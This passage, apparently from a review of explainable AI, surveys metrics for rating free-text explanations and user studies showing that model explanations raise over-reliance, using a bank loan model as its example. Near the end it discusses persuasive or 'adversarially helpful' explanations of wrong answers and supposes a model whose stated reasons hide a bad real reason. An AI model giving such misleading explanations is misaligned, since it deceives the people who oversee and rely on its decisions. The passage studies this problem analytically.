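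But the restatement already contains the answer. If the evaluator gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.99 after reading it, even a perfect explanation can add only 0.01. Jiang and colleagues make this objection, and their own measure, RORA, tries to make the evaluator ignore leaked answers:

1. A small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. Integrated Gradients then identifies the words it relies on, such as "True". The model is deliberately too simple to follow an argument, so these words are probably leaks.
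2. A second model rewrites those words once for each possible answer, which produces versions ending in "The answer is True" and "The answer is False".
3. An evaluator learns to predict the correct answer from all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that differs between them.
4. The score is the average of log *p*(answer | question and explanation) from this evaluator, minus log *p*(answer | question) from another that never sees explanations.

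The table shows the results on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts. The last row is the gain in accuracy, not adjusted for leakage.

| Measure | Facts | Facts with leak | Restatement | Bare leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| Plain gain | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

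Only RORA produces the right order. REV even rates the bare leak highest, which is the failure it was supposed to prevent.

Jiang and colleagues also report that RORA ranks explanations from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Flan-T5 in the same order as human raters do. This is weaker support for RORA, because the plain gain in accuracy gives the same order. RORA's scores also depend heavily on the evaluator model. Switching from T5 to DeBERTa raised the score for the facts from 0.115 to 0.381, so only scores from the same evaluator are comparable.

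RORA might also treat a genuine reason as a leak. If almost every explanation of a refusal in the bank's files mentions missed payments, the small model will learn to associate "missed payments" with refusal and mark the phrase for rewriting. The rewriting model also receives the application as input, so it may restore the phrase, but this isn't guaranteed.

### A trained score on unfamiliar data

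All three measures require training evaluator models for each dataset. Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, looked for a score that works on new data without a human reference. They reused the largest version of the 2021 acceptability filter and called its output, a number between 0 and 1, the *Acceptability score*.

They trained two open models, T5-Large and OLMo-7B, to label texts and explain the labels. The training examples came from e-SNLI or e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with explanations by GPT-3. They then tested the models on 19 other datasets covering inference between sentences, fact-checking, and detecting invented content in summaries.

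Crowdworkers rated 1,560 explanations from 13 of the trained models on whether they justified the label. The table shows how strongly each automatic score correlated with their ratings. Themis, TigerScore and Auto-J are language models trained to evaluate generated text. TigerScore counts errors, so lower scores are better and its negative correlations indicate agreement with the crowdworkers.

| Task (dataset) | Acceptability | Themis | TigerScore | Auto-J |
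|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (SICK) | 0.47 | 0.40 | −0.22 | −0.01 |
| Fact-checking (VitaminC) | 0.47 | 0.39 | −0.26 | 0.16 |
| Summaries (XSUM Hallucination) | 0.48 | 0.33 | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| All three | 0.48 | 0.39 | −0.22 | 0.12 |

Surprisingly, a filter trained only to pick out acceptable explanations beat three newer, general-purpose evaluators. Still, a correlation of 0.48 is moderate, and too weak to judge a single explanation or separate two similar models. Human raters rated two of the T5 models almost equally (0.679 and 0.678), but the models' Acceptability scores were 0.418 and 0.519. The raters saw only explanations of correct answers, so the study doesn't show how a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer would score.

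Explanations transferred less well than labels. The OLMo model trained on 128 e-FEVER examples per class labelled summaries better than sentence pairs (66.8 against 61.0 on macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight). But its explanations were worse for summaries, with an Acceptability score of 22.1 out of 100 against 36.6 for sentence pairs. The summary datasets' source documents average more than 300 words, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this length makes good explanations harder to write. Human raters also gave the lowest marks to explanations of summaries.

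More training data sometimes led to lower-rated explanations. Human raters gave OLMo's explanations an average score of 0.41 when the model was trained on all of e-SNLI, compared with 0.64 when it was trained on 128 examples per class.

### Language models as judges

Many researchers now ask a general language model to rate explanations instead of training a model specially for the task. *XAI-Arena* (2026) proposes using such judges to rate the output of explanation methods. It reports that earlier studies in other areas found moderate to strong correlations between these judges' ratings and human ratings, but adds that the results depend on the wording of the prompt and the choice of judge.

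The best results come from narrow questions. In *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave yes-or-no verdicts on 60 forecast-related explanations and agreed with the majority of human raters on 92% to 93% of them (kappa 0.81 to 0.84).

Judges agree less with people when the criterion is vaguer. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used two judges and kept the lower of their scores. Their kappa with people was 0.86 on task accuracy and 0.75 on description quality, but only 0.48 on whether the plan for validating the explanation was sound. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), judges agreed well with 12 participants on whether explanations of software failures covered causes and useful actions, but less well on whether they were brief enough. In both studies, people also agreed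 less with each other on the harder criterion, so the judges don't account for all of the drop.

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared how a legal expert and language models judged whether passages extracted from court cases were sufficient to justify a predicted outcome. The expert's verdicts were stable, but the models often contradicted each other on the same document. The models' agreement with the expert was fair at best (a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4), and even that figure is unreliable because it comes from only 30 documents.

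*AppellateGen* (2026) reports better results in law, though for generated appeal judgments rather than explanations of a model's own answers. Across 50 cases, correlations between the automated judge's scores and those of four experts ranged from 0.77 for consistency of the verdict down to 0.45 for consistency with the facts, which is especially important in a legal judgment.

A judge may also have preferences unrelated to quality. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite research on models favouring their own text, and *AppellateGen* consulted its experts partly because of concern that judges reward length. A good correlation with experts doesn't rule out either bias. If a judge added half a point to every explanation from its own model family, it could still rank the explanations within each family correctly, but the comparison between families would be wrong. The bank could use a judge from a different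 family and check whether padding an explanation with empty sentences raises its score.

Even an unbiased judge that agreed perfectly with crowdworkers would reproduce their weakness for good grammar and leaked answers.

### Expertise and honest disagreement

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that plausibility ratings depend too much on who gives them. A medical explanation might read, "The raised troponin level rules out damage to the heart muscle." A patient may find the technical term reassuring, while a doctor will know that a raised level suggests the opposite. Averaging their ratings would give a dangerous explanation a middling score. Doctors should instead rate whether the reasoning is right, and patients whether they can follow it.

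Their other criticism is that a single reference or an average score treats legitimate disagreement as error. In hate-speech detection, people with different backgrounds may label the same post differently and give different reasons. Suppose three raters judge whether an explanation justifies calling a post hateful, on the four-point scale that Marasović and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used. If two answer "yes" (1) and one answers "no" (0), the average is 0.67. Three answers of "weak yes" give the same average, so it doesn't show whether the raters disagreed or all found the explanation only partly convincing.

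A unanimity rule also leaves the result dependent on who the raters are. When Wiegreffe and colleagues tested their filter, they counted an explanation as acceptable only if all three raters accepted it. They acknowledge that their raters came mainly from Western, English-speaking countries and that other groups might judge differently.

People also differ on whether an answer needs an explanation. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, asked three raters about 200 instructions that GPT-4 had answered. The raters would have explained their own answers in between 50% and 74.5% of cases. At least two raters agreed that 137 of GPT-4's answers contained an explanation, and 86 of those answers used illustrations such as examples. Kunz and Kuhlmann give the example of explaining 12 / 4 as sharing a 12-slice pizza among four people. This helps a child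 understand division, but it doesn't show a developer how the model calculated the answer.

This criticism has limits, because some disagreement is just carelessness. Asking the same raters again a week later would help to identify it, since a rater with a real view of a post should mostly repeat it and a careless one will not. Experts are also expensive. Herrewijnen and colleagues use their medical and hate-speech cases as illustrations and do not measure how much the choice of rater changes a score.

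### Choosing a score

A filter like the 2021 one suits a bank that wants to choose the best of several drafts for each customer. Ideally, it would be trained on ratings from loan officers and applicants instead of crowdworkers. The Acceptability score was trained on ratings of explanations for sentence pairs, so the bank would first have to check it against human ratings of loan explanations.

RORA is the better choice for testing whether a model's explanations contain reasons or just restate the decision, though it works on whole collections of explanations and needs a known set of answers. LAS suits developers who want to know whether explanations help an observer predict the model's outputs, provided enough of the explanations don't give those outputs away. REV is hard to recommend when restating the decision is enough to give the answer. Word overlap is of little use for free text, but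 kappa is still reasonable for highlighted words if several people have marked the same texts.

To monitor thousands of explanations a day, the bank could use a language model as a judge with narrow questions, such as "Does this text name a fact from the application?" Staff could regularly rate a fresh sample to check the model's judgments. If wrong advice could harm someone, a person who knows the subject has to read the explanation.

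## Do explanations improve human decisions?

A loan officer who reads a model's explanation still has to decide whether to follow the model. The explanation helps if the officer then accepts more of the model's right answers, rejects more of its wrong ones, or decides faster without making more mistakes. In most experiments so far, explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. Researchers call accepting a wrong answer *over-reliance*.

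### How to score a person and a model together

Suppose the bank gives its loan officers 100 old applications for which it already knows the right decisions. The model gets 80 of them right. One group of officers decides without the model, a second sees the model's answers, and a third sees the answers with explanations. The table shows the average number of right decisions in each group, using invented numbers.

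| Who decides | Model right (80 files) | Model wrong (20 files) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 56 | 12 | 68 |
| Model alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Officers with the answer | 68 | 10 | 78 |
| Officers with the answer and an explanation | 76 | 4 | 80 |

The explanation raises the total from 78 to 80, which would look like a success in a study that reported only the average. But the officers now accept 16 of the model's 20 mistakes, up from 10. They also do no better than the model alone, so having them review the model's decisions doesn't improve the bank's accuracy. A person and a model are worth combining, at least for accuracy, if together they do better than either one alone, which researchers call *complementary performance*.

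### When people and models are equally good

Early studies seemed to show that explanations helped, because people did better with an explained recommendation than alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight of these studies and found none with complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either alone. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, for example, they were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time.

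Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 crowdworkers and paired them with models about as accurate as they were. Those who passed a screening test judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). People earned five cents for each correct decision and a bonus if they got more than 90% right. The model was 84% accurate on the reviews, so they could not earn the bonus just by copying it.

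Everyone who had the model's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short expert-written argument for the LSAT questions.

The model improved people's decisions. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, compared with 84% for the model alone. Adding highlights gave 88%. No kind of explanation significantly beat showing just the answer and confidence on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

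Book reviews were an exception to this pattern, because people did about 5% better with highlights than with confidence alone when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to people, and that people may have learned to rely on the model less because they saw the correct answer after each decision.

People also liked help that made no clear difference to their accuracy. On beer reviews, 70% found the model's assistance useful when it included highlights chosen by an expert, compared with 57% when they saw only the model's confidence. A bank that asked its officers whether they valued the explanations could easily misjudge how the explanations affected accuracy.

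### Quick to read and hard to doubt

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations that ChatGPT wrote, running GPT-3.5. The researchers gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to judge. One of the true claims was "Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and it has more than 13 moons".

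Sixteen people saw only the claims. The others also saw either ten passages from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, both, or two ChatGPT explanations arguing for opposite verdicts. The table splits their accuracy by whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation of the claim gave the right verdict.

| What people saw | ChatGPT right (%) | ChatGPT wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
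| Passages | 79 | 54 |
| Explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |
| Arguments for both verdicts | 73 | 56 |

Over all claims, people who read explanations were right 74% of the time and people who read passages 73%, compared with 59% for those who saw only the claim. Explanations were also faster to use than passages, taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were right less than half the time. ChatGPT's own verdicts were 78% accurate, so people who read its explanations would have done slightly better on average by always copying its verdict.

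Many participants wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia. They wrote this even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others knew nothing about the subject and trusted ChatGPT.

When readers did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT labeled as false the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes, a former US chief justice, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. Its explanation then gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as a cemetery in the Bronx. One participant noticed that this supported the claim.

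Each condition had only 16 people, so small differences in the table mean little. But the fall from 49% to 35% on wrong answers was statistically significant, and a larger experiment found the same tendency.

### Explanations compared with links

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people each answered eight factual questions with the help of a fictional assistant called Theta. The questions came from a set that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Theta answered four of each person's eight questions correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

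The first two columns of figures show how often people answered correctly. The last two combine these rates for an assistant that is right 50% of the time, as Theta was, and for one that is right 90% of the time. The 90% column assumes that people would react to each answer as they did in the experiment.

| What came with the answer | Theta right (%) | Theta wrong (%) | Average, 50% accurate | Average, 90% accurate |
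|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 21.8 | 44.5 | 62.7 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 | 47.7 | 72.1 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 31.8 | 52.6 | 69.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 23.1 | 51.5 | 74.2 |

The second row resembles the invented loan results. Adding an explanation to the answer raised average accuracy from 44.5% to 47.7%, but people accepted more of Theta's wrong answers (82.8% instead of 78.2%). They became more confident whether the answer was right or wrong. Sources did better because they helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

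Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the assistant is right. Sources alone give the highest average accuracy when it is right half the time, but adding an explanation gives higher accuracy once it is right more than about 57% of the time. Explanations could therefore raise average accuracy at a bank with an accurate model while making its officers worse at catching the remaining mistakes. This projection is rough because people would probably trust a better assistant more and check it less.

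Three of Theta's twelve explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is just under half. Here too, people agreed with Theta less often when its explanation contradicted itself, but the rate was still discouragingly high at 69.7%, compared with 83.3% for consistent explanations. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so those three questions may differ from the others in other ways.

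### Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

People might be better at resisting bad arguments about subjects they understand. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about everyday life, on which almost everyone is an expert. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer, and people rated how plausible the answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

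For example, one question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o's argument against it was that people in many households share bedrooms.

On questions about social situations, an argument of this kind against the right answer lowered its average rating by 1.39 points, and one for a wrong answer raised that answer's rating by 0.47. Right answers with an argument against them averaged 2.72, slightly below the 2.81 for wrong answers with an argument in their favour. The effects were similar on general everyday questions, but the right answers were still rated higher.

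Arguments for correct answers lowered those answers' ratings by 0.26 points on the social questions and 0.44 on the others. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues at length that an obvious answer is plausible, people start to doubt that it is correct.

The study is large, with 3,000 ratings, but people rated answers one at a time and never chose between them. The ratings without arguments also came from an earlier study that used the same questions. The results are good evidence that a model's arguments can change what people believe about familiar subjects, but weaker evidence about what people would decide.

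Herrewijnen and colleagues cite *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), which treats persuasive explanations as a possible attack on people's trust, as evidence that people often find a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer is wrong. They also cite Ajwani and colleagues, who call an explanation *adversarially helpful* if it makes a wrong answer look right. An ordinary request can produce such an explanation, even if nobody means to deceive. If a clerk asks the bank's model to justify a mistaken refusal, a model that follows instructions well will write the best case it can.

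### Can the reader check the answer?

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that explanations rarely produce complementary performance because an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and most explanations don't.

Suppose a model's output is that 8,051 is not a prime number. Checking this by hand takes a while, but if the output also includes 83 × 97 = 8,051, the reader can confirm it with one multiplication, regardless of how the model found the two numbers. With the bank's paragraph about missed payments, the officer can check that the applicant missed two payments, but he can't determine from this whether she will repay £12,000.

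Much of the evidence fits this argument. Readers caught ChatGPT's mistake about Hughes because the explanation contained the facts they needed. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% of the time for those who had sources but did not click. The people who clicked may have been more careful, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference.

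Other results show that being able to check an answer isn't enough to prevent mistakes. People given both Wikipedia passages and ChatGPT's explanation could check the explanation against the passages, and they spent 2.7 minutes on each claim. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they were right only 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people given the passages alone. The samples are too small to be sure that adding the explanation lowered accuracy, but having the passages clearly prevented fewer errors than one would hope.

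An explanation can also lead people to stop checking the model's answer. If a beer review opens with praise but ends with a complaint, a model may wrongly call it positive and highlight the first sentence. Bansal and colleagues point out that a reader could easily stop there and miss the complaint. The whole review is on the screen and takes seconds to read, so the reader can easily verify the answer with or without the explanation.

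The arguments about everyday life pose a different problem. The radio question doesn't say whether the person shares a bedroom, so when the argument raises that possibility, the reader can't confirm it or rule it out. This seems to be enough to lower the rating.

Fok and Weld's argument therefore holds up best as the claim that an explanation must at least be checkable to help people catch a model's mistakes. An explanation people can't check can still be useful. If the model is much more accurate than its users, an explanation that merely persuades them to accept its answers will raise their average accuracy. But the bank could get much the same result by telling its officers to follow the model.

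### Arguments for both sides

Showing people the case for each answer is the most direct way to stop them from accepting one-sided arguments, and Herrewijnen and colleagues propose something similar for doctors. In Si and colleagues' experiment, it raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims that ChatGPT had got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims ChatGPT had got right. Since ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, overall accuracy works out at roughly 69%, compared with 74% for a single explanation.

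The loss occurs because a model can write a convincing argument for a false claim. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for career wins, with 2,326. ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated that he ranked third, while its argument against it correctly ranked him fifth. A reader who doesn't know baseball has no good way to choose between them. In about a quarter of cases, readers relied on both texts supporting the same verdict, which happened when ChatGPT failed to argue for the other one. That clue may disappear as models become better at following instructions.

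Bansal and colleagues tried to avoid the loss by showing both sides only when the model's confidence was low. People's final accuracy did not significantly improve, even though seven of the model's eight mistakes on each set of reviews were in the less confident half. They agreed with the model less often in those cases, but to benefit from doubting it, they also had to find the right answer themselves.

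### Sources that people actually open

Theta's sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Some participants wrote that the presence of links made an answer more credible. In this experiment, all the links were real and most of the information they led to was accurate, but an assistant that attached irrelevant links might gain the same credibility without deserving it.

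In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the sources easier to read by putting them on the same screen as the answer. In their experiment, 208 crowdworkers saw eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with a verdict from Qwen 2.5 14B, the model's certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents that opened with a click. Participants could use the verdict or ask for more research. Sixty-four percent opened both documents for every claim.

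A third of the participants got an explanation of the verdict, a third got an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and the rest got only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty. The first group used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time, the second 32.1% and the third 35.5%, but these differences were not statistically significant. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations do not necessarily cause over-reliance when people can see the evidence.

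The evidence may plausibly have made the difference, but everyone in the experiment had it, so the experiment can't show that it did. The choice was also easier than in the other studies, because someone with doubts could ask for more research without deciding whether the claim was true, while a loan officer eventually has to approve or refuse.

The explanations did change how people used the evidence. Among participants without a proper explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants judged a document credible because it contained statistics. A bank that shows its officers the evidence should therefore say where each figure comes from.

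### Saying how certain the model is

The same experiment shows why a statement of uncertainty has to be accurate. Warren and colleagues chose claims on which the model was wrong as often when its certainty was high as when it was low. The certainty percentage therefore didn't indicate whether a verdict was right, but people still used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and only 46.5% of the low-certainty ones.

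Showing people a model's confidence helps them if the model is usually less certain when it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues adjusted their review models' confidence to match how often the models were right, and people who saw the confidence scores did better than both the model alone and people working alone. Expressing uncertainty in words can also help. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance, though Kim and colleagues note that only some ways of expressing uncertainty have helped.

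Explaining the uncertainty may be harder than stating it. One claim was that a windmill could never produce as much energy as it took to build. The model called this false with 31% certainty, which is strange for a choice between true and false. The explanation listed the words "never generate" in one document as a reason for doubt, although they came from a headline that denied the claim. A developer might learn that the model is responding to matching words. A reader who wants to know about windmills will probably be confused, and several participants complained that such explanations were hard to follow.

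### Deciding before seeing the answer

The last remedy is to ask people for their own judgement before they see the model's. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing*, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that it can reduce over-reliance. A loan officer who has already written "approve" needs a reason to change his mind when the model outputs "refuse".

Asking for a first judgement should work best with people who know enough to make a reasonable one. Most people's first guess on Theta's questions would have been wrong, and committing to it could make them reject good advice. Making a first judgement also takes time, which removes one of the main advantages of an explanation. The bank could save time by asking for one only on a sample of applications, or on those where a mistake would do the most harm.

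Wording the task differently may have some of the same effect. In a pilot for Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants were asked whether each claim was true. They often read the evidence and ignored the model, so the researchers instead asked whether they would use the model's verdict. Only three people had taken part by then, but the pilot raises the possibility that officers who review the model's decisions think less about the application than officers who make the decisions themselves.

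### Would a faithful explanation work better?

These experiments provide little evidence about faithfulness, because hardly any of them varied it. Experts wrote the LSAT explanations, which had no connection to the model's computation. Kim and colleagues got explanations for Theta's wrong answers by telling ChatGPT that each one was correct and asking why. Palta and colleagues likewise assigned GPT-4o a side to argue. These texts are good for testing persuasion, but most are not a model's explanation of an answer it had chosen.

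People may not notice the difference. Kim and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had used ChatGPT to answer questions. Nine took its responses as at least a partly faithful account of how it had reached the answer, some because the response went step by step and others because it cited sources.

Warren and colleagues came closest to testing whether faithfulness matters. They based their explanations of the model's uncertainty on passages that had measurably affected its certainty, using a method that Sun and colleagues designed to be faithful to the model's prediction process. They did not base their explanations of the verdict on such evidence. People did not use the model's verdicts significantly better with one kind of explanation than with the other. However, this was not a fair comparison of faithful and unfaithful text, because the two kinds explained different things and the researchers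 edited both by hand.

The results may also change with newer models and other users. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 14B are all well behind current systems. Newer models may contradict themselves less, which would remove the clue that readers used most often to reject ChatGPT's wrong explanations. The explanations were at most a few paragraphs long, while a reasoning model's chain of thought can be many pages long. Most participants were crowdworkers who spent less than half an hour on unfamiliar questions. A loan officer knows more about credit than the participants knew about baseball, and might use the same model for years. But the officer would learn of its mistakes slowly, since a borrower can take years to default and the bank rarely finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid.

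Faithfulness probably matters most when the model's real reason is bad. An officer who reads that the model refused the applicant because she lives in Elmfield has an obvious reason to overrule it. If he instead reads about her missed payments and her rent, he can check both in her file, find them accurate and confirm the refusal.
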